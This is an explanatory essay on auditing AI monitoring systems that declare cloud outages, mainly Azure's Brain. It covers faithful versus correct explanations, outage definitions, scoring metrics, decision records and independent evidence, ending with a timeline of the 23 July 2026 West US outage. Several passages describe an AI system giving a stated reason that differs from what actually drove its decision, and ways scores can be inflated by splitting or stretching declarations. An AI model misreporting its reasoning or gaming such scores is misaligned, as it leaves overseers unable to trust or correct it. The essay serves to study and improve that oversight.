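# Auditing AI monitoring systems that declare and explain their own incidents

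## What these monitoring systems decide and what they say about it

Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, need to know at every moment whether many thousands of machines and programs are working. A running service constantly emits telemetry, which includes error rates, delays and logs. Traditional monitoring software alerts an on-call engineer when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, and the engineer works out what has happened. Providers have begun to hand parts of that judgement to AI monitoring systems, which read a service's telemetry and decide whether it is working properly. Some of these systems also decide when a problem officially counts as an outage, stop software updates, write to customers, and give reasons for their decisions.

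The main documented case is Brain, the system Microsoft uses to monitor its cloud platform, Azure. *Meet Brain* (2026), a blog post of 2 July by Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, describes the system's inputs, its outputs and the actions they trigger. Microsoft built Brain because Azure produces more data than any team can read. Azure spans more than 80 regions and over 500 datacenters, and its telemetry runs to 79 billion events a minute, according to *AIOps Unleashed*, a 2025 talk by Xu, the engineer who leads Azure's work on AIOps (the use of AI to run computer systems). Microsoft concedes that it still sometimes learns of a fault from a customer first.

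### One event through Brain

Brain takes in three classes of signal. The first is service-level indicators, the standard measures of a service's performance that Azure's customers and operators already see on their dashboards. The second combines monitors that individual service teams have built for their own products with wider telemetry on software releases, the volume of support requests and the dependencies between services. The third is "third-party indicators", a term Microsoft does not explain. Brain interprets these signals using a running model of Azure, which Microsoft calls a digital twin. The model contains a map of the dependencies between components, the expected and current behaviour of each service, the changes under way, a record of past incidents, and the errors and delays that customers are experiencing.

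Brain evaluates subjects, each of which may be a service, a region, a deployment unit or a single customer's resource. For each subject, it returns a health state, a severity, an impact and "the reason for its conclusion". Together these make up a determination, the system's conclusion about one subject at one time.

Other software then acts on the determination. The determination can lead to a declaration, which is the decision to officially treat a problem as an outage. Microsoft bases this decision on "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. The software can also notify the affected subscriptions and regions and route the incident to the team that should fix it. If a software or configuration change is being released in stages across machines or regions (a rollout), the software can pause it by automatically stopping the release before the next stage.

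Microsoft illustrates this with a rollout that goes wrong. As a change moves through Azure, the error rate in one region begins to rise gradually. Without Brain, the team that owns the service sees the rise on its dashboard. The team behind an upstream dependency (something the service relies on) sees a different metric change. The deployment team sees a release proceeding normally. The three teams join a call to work out what is happening while the rollout reaches more regions and support tickets accumulate.

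Brain's model already includes the rollout, its purpose and its route. The system correlates the rising errors with the rollout, checks that correlation against the map of dependencies, and compares the pattern with past cases to distinguish a minor fluctuation from real degradation. It also identifies which customers use the affected resources. It then makes a single determination that the rollout is causing customer-visible impact in this region and that resolving the problem requires a pause. The deployment system stops the rollout for as long as the determination holds. The incident system opens one incident that identifies the upstream dependency, instead of the three that separate teams might have opened. The communication system drafts a notice to the affected customers in plain English. Microsoft says the determination takes seconds, compared with minutes for people working from separate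 tools.

Microsoft wrote this example as an illustration, but similar incidents do happen. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a gateway update that moved through Azure's regions on 30 September and 1 October 2026 and overloaded a control service in one region after another. Microsoft writes "We paused this update", which could mean that either an automated gate or an engineer paused it.

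### One determination, many readers

All the downstream systems use the same determination and supporting evidence, which Microsoft presents as the design's main strength. "None of those downstream systems are doing their own investigation," the post explains. This saves time during an outage, but it also means that one error reaches every system at once.

Suppose a failing network link caused the errors in the example, and the rollout reached the region at the same moment by coincidence. The deployment system would stop a harmless release, the incident would go to engineers who could not fix it, customers would read a wrong explanation, and the link would keep failing. Anyone who checked afterwards would find the rollout named as the cause in the deployment log, the incident ticket and the customer notice. This agreement would not be evidence that the rollout was at fault, because all three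 records would have copied the same conclusion.

When several systems copy one determination, their agreement adds no evidence that it is correct. If three teams investigated independently and each blamed the wrong thing one time in ten, all three would be wrong together one time in a thousand. Three systems that copy a determination with the same error rate are all wrong one time in ten. Real teams share some telemetry and talk to one another, so the rate at which they are all wrong lies somewhere in between, but they can still disagree. Microsoft treats disagreement between separate systems as a defect to eliminate, which is reasonable for someone trying to end an outage. But auditors lose useful evidence when it is eliminated, because a disagreement shows that at least one of the systems is wrong and where to look.

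In October 2025, a faulty configuration change took down Azure's content delivery network after a software bug let it past the protection that should have blocked it, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. ITPro does not link the outage to Brain, and it is relevant here only because it shows that a safeguard many services depend on can itself fail.

### A stated cause and a stated reason

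Brain's fourth output, the reason for its conclusion, can mean two things. It may be a stated cause, which is what made the Azure service fail, according to the output. An example is "The rollout is causing customer-visible impact." Or it may be a stated reason, which is what led Brain to its decision, according to the output, such as "Errors rose in each region as the rollout arrived there."

Ordinary incident notices combine explanations of what caused a failure and how it was detected. On 29 May 2026, requests to Azure's OpenAI service began to fail across several regions. Microsoft's *Azure status history* attributes the failures to high memory use in a load-balancing backend service. It also records that automated monitoring detected the problem after a drop in the share of successful calls, which explains the detection but not the failure. An engineer reading the notice needs both facts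 and can easily tell them apart, but someone auditing an automated system has to separate them deliberately because they call for different evidence.

A stated cause is correct if it matches what made the service fail. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, whether or not the decision was right. The two properties vary independently. Imagine that a monitoring system declares an outage, blames the rollout, and gives as its reason that the errors rose in step with the rollout's arrival. Four situations could lie behind that same output:

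| | Faithful stated reason | Unfaithful stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct stated cause** | The rollout broke the service, and the match in timing led the system to declare. | The rollout broke the service, but a surge in support requests led the system to declare. The timing played no part. |
| **Incorrect stated cause** | A network link failed. The system did rely on the match in timing, which was a coincidence. | A network link failed. A surge in support requests led the system to declare, and the timing played no part. |

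The service was down in all four cells, so the declaration was right every time. A record of correct declarations therefore doesn't show that either kind of explanation is reliable.

The case in the upper right cell is the hardest to notice. The review that engineers write after the incident would find that the rollout was indeed to blame, so the system's explanation would pass. Its operators would believe that it catches bad rollouts by their timing, when it had actually waited for customers to complain. The next bad rollout might reach several regions before enough customers complained. In the lower left cell, the system is wrong about the cause, but engineers can see from its faithful account which signal misled it, and they can repair that.

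Even correctness is less simple than the table suggests, because an incident can have several causes. Microsoft describes its post-incident reviews as timelines that trace cascading dependencies, and it has moved away from blaming a single "root cause". If a rollout exposes a weakness in a dependency, which then overloads a third service, a monitoring system that names only one of the three is only partly correct.

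Microsoft does not disclose how Brain generates its reason. According to the post, Brain makes each determination by reasoning "simultaneously" across the dependency map, current behaviour, planned changes, past patterns and customer-side evidence. A short explanation has to leave most of that out, so its value depends on how its contents are selected. Software that reports which inputs carried the most weight in the decision would give an auditor something close to a measurement, whereas a likely explanation composed afterwards by a language model from the case file would read just as well and may have no connection to the decision. Microsoft has used more than one method in its earlier systems.

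### From automatic notices to written reasons

According to *Managing Cloud Health with AIOps*, a set of slides by Chen, an Azure data-science manager, the first version of Brain (Blackout Resilient Azure Intelligence Network) went into production in early 2019. The slides report that more than 100 major services use it.

In 2020, Kubba told customers in *Advancing the outage experience* that automatic notices had made up more than half of Azure's outage communications in the previous quarter. Kubba, who oversaw those communications, planned to have Azure notify customers in more kinds of cases without waiting for a person to confirm the impact. He argued that too much time has passed by the time an engineer has looked into an alert. He also warned that writing to customers at every suspicion would raise false alarms, and that a customer whose own software had broken might take a false alarm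 as the explanation and look no further. That August, Mackie's *Microsoft Turns to 'AIOps' for Better Azure Outage Announcements* (2020) covered the promise of faster and more open communication. Public discussion at this stage concerned speed and accuracy, and not yet whether a machine could explain its decisions.

Monitoring systems began to write explanations with the arrival of language models. *Assess and Summarize* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Oasis, a Microsoft system that first assesses how far an outage reaches by grouping related incidents, then uses a fine-tuned model from the GPT-3 family to write a summary for engineers. Microsoft had introduced the assessment step more than three years before the paper and added the writing step much later, so the component that writes the summary is separate from the one that makes the judgement. This is a sensible way to brief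 a busy engineer. If a system built this way had to explain its own decision, however, the writing component could report only what the deciding component had passed to it, and might fill any gap with something plausible.

Microsoft's Triangle System, in production since mid-2024, combines the two steps. Each of its AI agents represents one engineering team and uses past incidents and the team's troubleshooting guides to decide whether to accept or reject an incoming incident. When an agent accepts, it gives its reasoning and an engineer reviews the case. When it rejects, the incident goes back to the previous team, moves on to another or waits in the queue for a person. By January 2025 six teams were using these agents, and Microsoft reported 90 per cent accuracy, presumably for the decisions to accept or reject, since it gave no figure for the quality of the reasoning. Microsoft also wrote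 that language models can "articulate all the steps involved in their thought processes", which assumes that their explanations are faithful. A model generates its explanation as it does any other text, so someone has to test whether the explanation describes how the model reached its decision.

Complicated systems make such testing harder. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* observes that most earlier research placed language models inside complex multi-agent systems. When a diagnosis was wrong, nobody could tell whether the model's reasoning or the surrounding software had caused the error.

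By 2025, Microsoft's plans called for automating most stages of handling an incident. Xu's slides for a keynote scheduled for 3 May (Cloud Intelligence / AIOps Workshop, 2025) list Brain's components as automatic outage declaration, customer communication, triage, root-cause analysis, mitigation and checks on the health of deployments. Xu also reported that engineers lost confidence quickly, would not accept a single false alarm, wanted to be able to override the system, and had a "need to understand why for everything". Research on the declaration step continues. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 include two by Microsoft staff, one on detecting outages and one on selecting candidate outages for a prediction model.

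*AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, describes agents that support site reliability engineering, Google's discipline for keeping its services running. One agent looks for abnormal behaviour and raises alerts. Another groups the alerts and adds context, and automated handlers then deal with many of them before an engineer needs to look. Other agents investigate incidents, sometimes fix them without human help, and manage communications inside and outside the company. Brain can officially declare an outage, but *AI in SRE* describes no agent that can.

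Google's published standard is stricter about explanation. Its agents must be able to explain why and how they took an action, and which options they considered and rejected. An auditor can then ask what evidence would have led the agent to choose a rejected option, and test whether the agent chooses it when given that evidence. Malesevic and Heiser add that today's AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outputs. This complicates replay, which means running the same version of a system again on the saved inputs of a past decision.

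### Counting right and wrong decisions

Two measures recur whenever Microsoft or anyone else describes how well such a system performs. Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that were right. Recall is the share of real events that the system caught. The counts below are invented, and cover 10,000 occasions on which a monitoring system checked a service:

| | Outage | No outage | Total |
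|---|---|---|---|
| **System declared an outage** | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| **System did not declare** | 10 | 9,942 | 9,952 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Precision is 40 out of 48, or 83 per cent, so about one declaration in six was a false alarm. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, because the system missed ten real outages. Improving one usually worsens the other. A system that declares an incident at the slightest sign of trouble will miss few outages but raise many false alarms, a trade-off that worried Kubba in 2020.

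Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, would be a poor substitute because a system that never declared an incident would score 99.5 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent here. Accuracy is even more misleading in practice, since Chen puts the ratio of abnormal to normal cases at 1 to 10,000.

Someone also has to assign each case to a column. This requires ground truth, the best account of what happened, established without relying on the system under audit. Chen lists the "lack of canonical ground truth" among the main challenges for Brain, but reports precision and recall above 98 per cent in the same slides. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that detection precision had "improved significantly" on the services where Brain evaluates resource health, but published no counts.

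The definitions are missing too. The July post ends with questions that Microsoft says its engineers have to answer next: whose definition of a healthy service applies, which team is right when two disagree about a service's health, and what state Azure is in when the platform is degrading but no customer has felt it yet. Each answer would move cases from one column of the table to the other. Brain already makes determinations in production, so Microsoft presumably has working answers internally. It promised to set them out in the next post of the series, which had not appeared when it revised the first post on 11 August 2026.

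Microsoft nevertheless argues in its post that once AI agents share one model of Azure's health, their conclusions all rest on a single picture, which "is one you can audit". An auditor would need to test that claim, but Microsoft does not specify who "you" might be or which records that person would receive. If supporting evidence accompanies every determination, that supports the claim, because some record of the evidence exists at the moment of decision and the company could keep it.

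Outsiders have seen little of it so far. On 23 July 2026, three weeks after the post appeared, a maintenance error disrupted Azure's West US region for almost five hours. According to flyingpenguin's *Bad Brain*, a hostile piece on a personal blog, Microsoft's preliminary review credited alerts about degraded services with detecting the problem and human engineers with diagnosing it, and did not mention the company's AI systems. If that account is accurate, a customer could not tell from the review whether Brain raised those alerts or had no part in the response.

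## Defining an incident and keeping a record that can be checked

Someone has to define an outage before anyone can judge whether a declaration is right. The auditor therefore also faces two of the questions that Microsoft left open about Brain: what baseline a degraded service is compared with, and whose definition of healthy applies.

Microsoft partly addresses how to define an incident in its guidance for customers who monitor their own software on Azure. It recommends three states (healthy, degraded and unhealthy), each with a measurable definition, and calls health a relative concept. For example, two virtual machines of the same type may need different definitions because one runs a program that depends on processor speed and the other runs one that depends on memory. A different Azure product, which manages industrial devices, has four states (Available, Degraded, Unavailable and Unknown),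 each with a reason code. The "Unknown" state is useful in an audit because, without it, the system has to guess when telemetry stops arriving.

### What counts as an outage

Suppose that 2 per cent of requests to a service in one region fail for 12 minutes. The region carries 5 per cent of the service's traffic, and almost no requests fail elsewhere. The definitions below are invented, but a provider could reasonably adopt any of them.

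| Definition of an outage | Does the episode count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of requests fail in any region for at least 5 minutes | Yes | It passes both limits. |
| More than 5% of requests fail in any region for at least 5 minutes | No | Too few requests fail. |
| More than 1% of requests fail in any region for at least 15 minutes | No | It ends three minutes too soon. |
| More than 1% of requests fail worldwide for at least 5 minutes | No | Only 0.1% of worldwide requests fail. |
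| More than half of any customer's requests fail for at least 5 minutes | It depends | The failures may fall on a few customers or on everyone. |

A monitoring system that declared an outage here would be right under the first definition but raising a false alarm under the second. The average in the last row could mean that one customer in fifty lost the service completely, or that every customer saw one request in fifty fail, in which case most software would simply have tried again. Microsoft's guidance gives the example of a healthy machine that processes 95 per cent of requests within 500 milliseconds, a test that a service could pass throughout the episode.

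The comparison also needs a baseline. The episode breaches a fixed limit of 1 per cent. Compared with the service's recent behaviour, it is a large change if the failure rate is usually 0.01 per cent, but a small one if it is usually 1.5 per cent. Recent behaviour is risky as the only baseline, because if the service slowly gets worse, the baseline does too. A third option is the level of service the provider has promised. A promise that 99.9 per cent of requests will succeed over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of total failure, and if traffic is steady, this episode is equivalent to 14 seconds of that. Whatever the baseline, the definition should set a minimum number of requests, since one failure among fifty requests at night is also a 2 per cent failure rate.

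A service can degrade before it harms anyone. For example, a storage service that has lost one of its three copies of the data is in worse condition, although every request still succeeds. Brain returns health state and impact as separate outputs, so it could record this as a degraded service with no affected customers. An auditor should score warnings about this kind of degradation separately from both outages and false alarms, because they are useful even though no customer has been harmed.

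Stating which service a claim is about settles some of the disagreements Microsoft mentions between teams. A database team and the team whose website depends on the database can disagree about whether there is an outage and both be right, if one is describing the database and the other the website. The auditor should also define an outage before looking at any of the monitoring system's decisions, and should not use the system's own definition. If an outage is defined as whatever crosses the system's thresholds, its decisions will almost always count as correct.

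### Matching declarations to real events

An outage and its declaration rarely start and end at the same times. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic test for matching the two intervals, which is that they overlap unless one ends before the other starts. One measure in *HCFM* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, applies this test by counting any declared interval that overlaps a real event as a hit, any other declaration as a false alarm, and any real event that no declaration overlaps as a miss.

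This rule is easy to exploit. A system that declared an outage at midnight and left it open all day would match every real outage that day, with no false alarms and no misses. A system can also raise its precision by splitting a correct declaration into several, even though this adds no information. If it makes one correct declaration and one false one, its precision is 50 per cent. If it splits the correct one into three shorter declarations, three of its four declarations are correct and its precision rises to 75 per cent.

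An auditor can prevent this by matching outages and declarations one to one, leaving any extras unmatched. The all-day declaration then counts as detecting only one outage, and the extra pieces of a split declaration count as duplicates. Joining intervals that are only a few minutes apart before matching helps, provided that the same maximum gap is used for outages and declarations.

The rule also needs a limit on lateness, or a declaration in the last minute of a five-hour outage would count as a full success. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) includes a measure that counts an alarm only if it falls within five time steps of the event's onset. Five steps are five minutes if telemetry arrives every minute and 25 minutes if it arrives every five, so an auditor should set the limit in minutes. *DQE* (2026) scores whether the detector caught each event and separately measures how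 far nearby detections fell from the event's boundary.

To limit how late a declaration can be, the auditor must know when the outage began. Yang and colleagues warn that real events often have ambiguous boundaries and that the people who label them disagree. Even extracting a start time from a published report can be difficult. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, compared six language models with human annotators on 460 reports. The best results matched the annotators' start times in all of the Azure reports and 96 per cent of Amazon's, but only 65 per cent of Google's. These figures measure how accurately models from 2025 and earlier extract the reported start time, which may itself be wrong. Where the start is uncertain, the auditor can record the earliest and latest plausible times and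 score the declaration against both.

### Full credit for one detected moment

Much of the research on anomaly detection, the automatic search for unusual stretches in a series of measurements, scores detectors on each moment separately. A detector that flags ten minutes of an hour-long outage then scores poorly, even though it would have alerted an engineer. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) credits Xu and colleagues (a different Xu from the Azure engineer) with introducing a remedy called point adjustment in 2018. If the detector flags any moment inside a real event, the scorer counts the whole event as flagged. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator who looks into one correct alert will find the rest of the event.

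A hypothetical detector flags one minute near the end of a 60-minute outage and ten other minutes when nothing was wrong. F1, a standard score that combines precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum.

| | Minute by minute | Point-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Outage minutes flagged** | 1 | 60 |
| **Outage minutes missed** | 59 | 0 |
| **False minutes** | 10 | 10 |
| **Precision** | 9% | 86% |
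| **Recall** | 2% | 100% |
| **F1** | 3% | 92% |

The detector was wrong ten times out of eleven, yet its adjusted precision is 86 per cent. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed how much point adjustment can inflate scores by evaluating random numbers as if they were a detector's output. On data from a water-treatment testbed, the random numbers had an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. On data from server machines, which are closer to a cloud provider's telemetry, the F1 was 0.804 with adjustment and 0.080 without it.

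Long events explain most of this. A system that raises an alarm at random in 5 per cent of minutes has a 95 per cent chance of hitting a 60-minute outage at least once, and that one hit earns credit for all 60 minutes. The timing of the hit makes no difference. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detection at the start of an event and another that begins three steps later both receive perfect recall.

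The reasoning behind point adjustment is that one alert can be enough to bring in an engineer. This is a good reason to count events, but point adjustment turns one caught event into many correct minutes, which then far outnumber the false ones. When one warning is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite F-score, which combines recall counted by event with precision counted by moment. The detector in the table would score 17 per cent on this measure. Kim and colleagues proposed applying point adjustment only when the detector has flagged at least a set percentage of the event.

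Lyu (2026) tested such replacements on 250 series of measurements in a single-author preprint, *Did We Actually Fix It?*, by checking how often a random detector reached 90 per cent of the score of the best of six real detectors. In a single run, it did so on 1 per cent of the series under range-based F1, which scores whole intervals, and on 11 per cent under affiliation F1, which gives credit for being close to an event. Keeping only the best of 41 random attempts raised these figures to 6 per cent and 98 per cent. A provider that scores several versions of its system and publishes the best result gains the same kind of advantage, so an auditor should ask for every result.

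Many papers, including Lyu's, also report the "best F1", the highest F1 score at any alarm threshold, which the scorer finds by using the correct answers. An audit has to score a production system at the threshold it was using when it made its decision.

### Scoring whole intervals

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, developed the range-based measures that held up well in Lyu's test. They give each real event its own recall score:

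recall for one event = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap

Existence is 1 if the system caught any part of the event and 0 if it caught none. Overlap is the share of the event that the declarations covered. Cardinality is 1 if at most one declaration overlapped the event. Otherwise it is a penalty for fragmentation, typically 1 divided by the number of declarations that overlapped it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much existence counts. Recall for the whole period is the average over all real events, so a five-minute outage counts as much as a five-hour one.

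Precision is calculated the same way, but it scores each declaration against the real events. The score is the share of the declaration that fell within real events, with a penalty if it touched more than one. It leaves out existence, because touching a real event is not enough to make a declaration good.

If an outage lasts from 10:00 to 11:00 and α is 0.5, a single declaration from 10:10 to 11:10 covers 50 of the 60 minutes, giving a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.83. If the system instead declares from 10:10 to 10:30 and again from 10:40 to 11:10, precision is still 0.83, but recall drops to 0.67 because the declarations cover less of the outage and split it in two. Merging two outages into one declaration lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Tatbul and colleagues saw this in temperature readings from an industrial machine, where a detector reported two real events as one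 and still had perfect recall.

The overlap term can also give more weight to early minutes. With the weighting that Tatbul and colleagues suggest for urgent cases, missing the first ten minutes of an hour-long outage lowers the overlap score by 30 per cent instead of 17 per cent. They tested this on two artificial sets of detections, one covering the front of each event and the other the back. The early-weighted F1 was 0.42 for the front set and 0.11 for the back set. The Numenta benchmark, an older scoring scheme designed to reward early detection, gave them similar scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

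This flexibility has drawbacks. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) objects that someone has to set the weights by hand, and that the method assumes the system made at least one detection. Precision is undefined in a month with no declarations. A provider could also try several sets of weights and publish the most flattering score. The auditor should therefore fix the weights in advance and publish the start and end times of every outage and declaration, so that others can recompute the scores.

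### What the decision record must contain

Scores show how often a system was right, but explaining a particular decision requires a record of how the system made it. Microsoft has not published what Brain saves with each determination. To replay one, and to judge what followed from it, an auditor would need these fields:

| Field | What an auditor can test with it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
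| **Input snapshot** | Whether the same inputs lead to the same decision | Replay uses corrected data that the system never had. |
| **Data missing or late at the time** | Whether the system misread the evidence or never received it | A system that lacked data appears to have ignored it. |
| **Versions of the model, prompt and thresholds** | Whether an update changed the system's behaviour | The auditor tests a different system. |
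| **Scores** | How close the decision came to going the other way | A narrow decision looks the same as a clear one. |
| **Alternatives considered** | Whether the system examined another explanation and rejected it | A rejected explanation looks the same as an overlooked one. |
| **Reason as first issued** | What the system claimed before engineers knew the answer | Hindsight improves the explanation. |
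| **Every later edit, with its time and author** | Who corrected the account, and when | The system gets credit for an engineer's finding. |
| **Actions triggered** | Which rollout stopped and which customers received a notice | Nobody can trace the consequences of a wrong determination. |
| **Human overrides** | How often engineers disagreed with the system, and who was right | The system gets credit or blame for decisions that people made. |

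The record needs to include both when each measurement was taken and when it reached the system, because some data arrives late. Suppose the system judges a region healthy at 10:06, and measurements showing errors from 10:03 onwards arrive at 10:09. Without the arrival times, anyone who queries the database the next day will see errors at 10:03 and conclude that the system ignored them.

Besides telemetry, the snapshot must include Brain's history of past incidents and their causes as it stood at the moment of the decision. That history grows after each incident, so if an auditor replays an old decision using today's version, the system may find the answer to the case already recorded there. The snapshot also needs the dependency map and the list of rollouts under way from the same moment, along with any replies the system received from other software while deciding. Because an AI system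 can produce different outputs from the same inputs, the auditor should save any random settings and run the unchanged case several times to measure how much the result varies.

A provider that keeps records only for declarations will have none for the outages its system missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 checks, it would have records for 48 declarations and none for the ten missed outages. Saving every input forever would be impractical at Azure's scale. A provider could instead save all inputs for a limited time, then keep those behind every declaration, those surrounding any outage discovered later, and a random sample of the rest.

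That limited time must be long enough for somebody to raise a question. Microsoft advises customers not to retain health data for more than 30 days, except in archives for purposes such as audits. It warns that archived data is hard to interpret without the configuration of the health model that produced it. Microsoft publishes post-incident reviews within three days for major incidents and 14 days for smaller ones. If Azure followed the 30-day advice, a customer who read a review on the fourteenth day would have 16 days to ask for the inputs. Microsoft has not disclosed how long Brain keeps them.

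Explanations also change after the event for good reasons. In 2021, Microsoft began sending customers a quick notice when a virtual machine failed and adding the root cause later, once automated analysis had identified the faulty component. But the record becomes misleading if the later text replaces the earlier one. Suppose a system declares an incident at 10:07 and gives a rollout as the cause, and at 11:30 an engineer corrects the ticket to name a failed network link. If only the final text survives, an auditor will see the right cause on an incident declared at 10:07 and conclude that the system had diagnosed the fault within minutes.

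## Finding out independently what happened

A decision record shows what information the monitoring system had at 10:07 and what it did next. But everything in the record passed through the system under audit, so the auditor needs other evidence to establish whether the service was really failing then.

Other sources of evidence can still fail for the same reasons as the monitoring system. If a source uses the same error counts, a counting mistake makes both wrong, and if it runs in the same datacenter, one power cut can stop both. Most available sources have some link of this kind, so an auditor should combine sources that are unlikely to fail together.

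### Six sources of evidence

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | How late it arrives | What it may share with the monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside probes** | Whether a service answers test requests | Faults that affect few customers or untested functions | Minutes | Network routes, or machines rented from the same provider |
| **Customers' own measurements** | Failures in real use | Periods without traffic | Minutes for the customer, often days for the auditor | The provider's logging products |
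| **Support tickets** | Faults that hurt someone, including rare ones | Customers who do not write in | Minutes to days | Ticket volume, which Brain reads |
| **Public user reports** | Large, visible failures | Small failures, and which company is at fault | Often 15 minutes or more | Possibly Brain's unexplained "third-party indicators" |
| **Post-incident reviews** | Causes inside the provider | Most small incidents | Days to weeks | Telemetry, and perhaps the system's own account |
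| **Injected faults** | A known cause, time and place | Faults that nobody thought of | No delay | The record of planned changes |

An outside probe is a program that sends a test request every minute or so and records whether it gets an answer. Its location determines what it can detect. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) reports that traffic into and out of Azure's West US region failed during the five-hour outage, while traffic within the region kept flowing. A probe inside West US that tested another machine there could have recorded a healthy service throughout.

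Too few probes can also miss a partial failure. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of requests failed for 12 minutes. One probe a minute would have had a 22 per cent chance of recording at least one failure, while fifty a minute would have recorded about 12 failures in 600 requests. A probe's internet connection can fail too, so the auditor should run probes from several networks and distrust a failure that appears on only one.

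Customers' logs cover real requests, including those to functions that nobody thought to probe. But customers often collect those logs with the provider's own tools. Barua reports that on 23 July Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warned that Azure metrics might arrive late because part of Azure's monitoring interface was down. Anyone watching those metrics through Datadog was still relying on Azure's own monitoring. Measurements that a customer's software takes directly and stores outside the provider's systems are better evidence. The auditor needs them from several customers, because a failure recorded by only one may come from that customer's own software.

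Support tickets can reveal faults too narrow for probes, such as one that affects a single unusual configuration. They are less useful for checking Brain, because it already uses the volume of support requests as an input. A surge of tickets about a confusing new billing page could mislead both Brain and an auditor. The text of the tickets helps because it describes what each customer experienced, and Microsoft lists only the volume among Brain's inputs. Tickets written before the provider's first notice are the most valuable, because after a notice some customers will blame Azure for faults in their own systems.

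Public complaints arrive quickly and are free to read. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) explains that the best-known site, Downdetector, collects reports in 15-minute blocks and registers a failure when they rise rapidly above their usual level. Users reach a cloud service through their own software and an internet connection, and often cannot tell which of the three has failed. Geo News' *Microsoft outage hits teams, outlook, 365 services worldwide* (2026) noted that people also reported trouble with Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and OpenAI on 23 July. Microsoft's explanation of the outage involves none of these companies, so some of those users probably blamed the wrong one.

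Users sometimes report problems when the provider has not declared an incident. On a Monday around the end of August 2026, Downdetector announced a rise in reports about Azure, the fourth Microsoft product to attract complaints within roughly two hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Azure Down?* found that Microsoft's official channels had not confirmed a major incident. Without other evidence, an auditor could not tell whether Azure had failed.

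*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared user reports from a complaints site called Outage Report with the official status pages of GitHub and Amazon's cloud, which listed five and four major issues respectively. The major failures overlapped with the complaints, but there was little overlap across all failures. The paper suggests that users and operators differ over which failures are worth reporting.

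Operators rarely publish every failure, so the researchers used official status pages as the ground truth for judging user complaints. When users complained but the page showed no incident, the researchers could not tell whether the users were mistaken or the operator had not reported a failure. The comparison supports using complaints to find large outages that a monitoring system missed, but it gives little reason to treat the absence of complaints as proof that a service was healthy.

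Post-incident reviews are usually the only public source on what went wrong inside a provider. According to Microsoft's *After an incident*, every incident that affects customers gets a short statement, which is final if the incident is small and its causes are already clear. Other incidents get a full review. An auditor who relied on full reviews would therefore see mostly large incidents, although a monitoring system is more likely to miss small ones. The reviewers also work for the provider, use its telemetry, and may start from the monitoring system's explanation.

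Press coverage seldom adds independent information. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026), Barua and the critical blog flyingpenguin all rely on Microsoft for their explanation of the July outage, so their agreement about the cause counts as one piece of evidence.

To inject a fault, engineers deliberately disconnect a test machine or slow down a database, note the time, and check the monitoring system's output. The auditor does not have to reconstruct what happened, because the engineers know exactly what the cause was, when the fault started and ended, and which resources it affected. Brain's model includes the changes under way on Azure, so the test must not appear among them, or Brain could get the answer from its model. The engineers must also disconnect the software that acts on Brain's determinations, because a successful test might otherwise stop a real rollout or send customers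 a false notice.

Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and they choose how many of each kind, so a system that catches 19 of 20 injected faults may not catch 95 per cent of real outages. Past incidents are a good source of tests because they include combinations of faults that the designers overlooked.

### The West US outage of 23 July 2026

The July outage began with such a combination. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review. Engineers had started a repair on one optical device in the network that carries traffic out of a datacenter. A defect in the software that determines a repair's scope expanded the repair to every optical device on the routes out of that datacenter. A safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would stay open. It tested each device separately,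 not the effect of isolating all of them together, so it passed the operation as safe. The devices then withdrew their routes, and the region lost its connection to the outside.

On Microsoft's instruments, physical links and the connections between routers "continued to appear healthy", and the symptoms resembled a routing problem elsewhere on the network. The engineers stopped all physical work in the region but still could not connect the outage to the repair, because the repair's preparatory steps had not succeeded. An auditor who used link status as ground truth would have concluded that the network was fine.

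Outsiders recorded the same outage at very different times. StatusGator's *Azure outage on July 23, 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells early warnings, claims its alert came 61 minutes before Microsoft acknowledged the problem. But Pingoru's *Active* (2026), an entry on another tracking site, includes a Microsoft notice from 15:50, which would cut that lead to 22 minutes. MongoDB's *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026) shows that the database company, which runs on Azure, was directing its customers to Azure's status page at 16:21, eight minutes before StatusGator says Microsoft acknowledged the problem.

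| Time (UTC) | What happened | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:44 | Customers begin to lose access. | Barua, from Microsoft's review |
| 14:45 | Microsoft's engineers examine traffic and recent changes. | Barua, from Microsoft's review |
| 15:06 | The first user report arrives. | StatusGator |
| 15:28 | StatusGator alerts its subscribers. | StatusGator |
| 15:50 | Microsoft posts a notice about West US. | Pingoru |
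| 16:21 | MongoDB tells customers it is investigating. | MongoDB |
| 17:45 | Engineers begin to reverse the change. | Barua, from Microsoft's review |
| 17:51 | The last user report arrives. | StatusGator |
| 18:26 | Engineers finish reversing the change. | Barua, from Microsoft's review |
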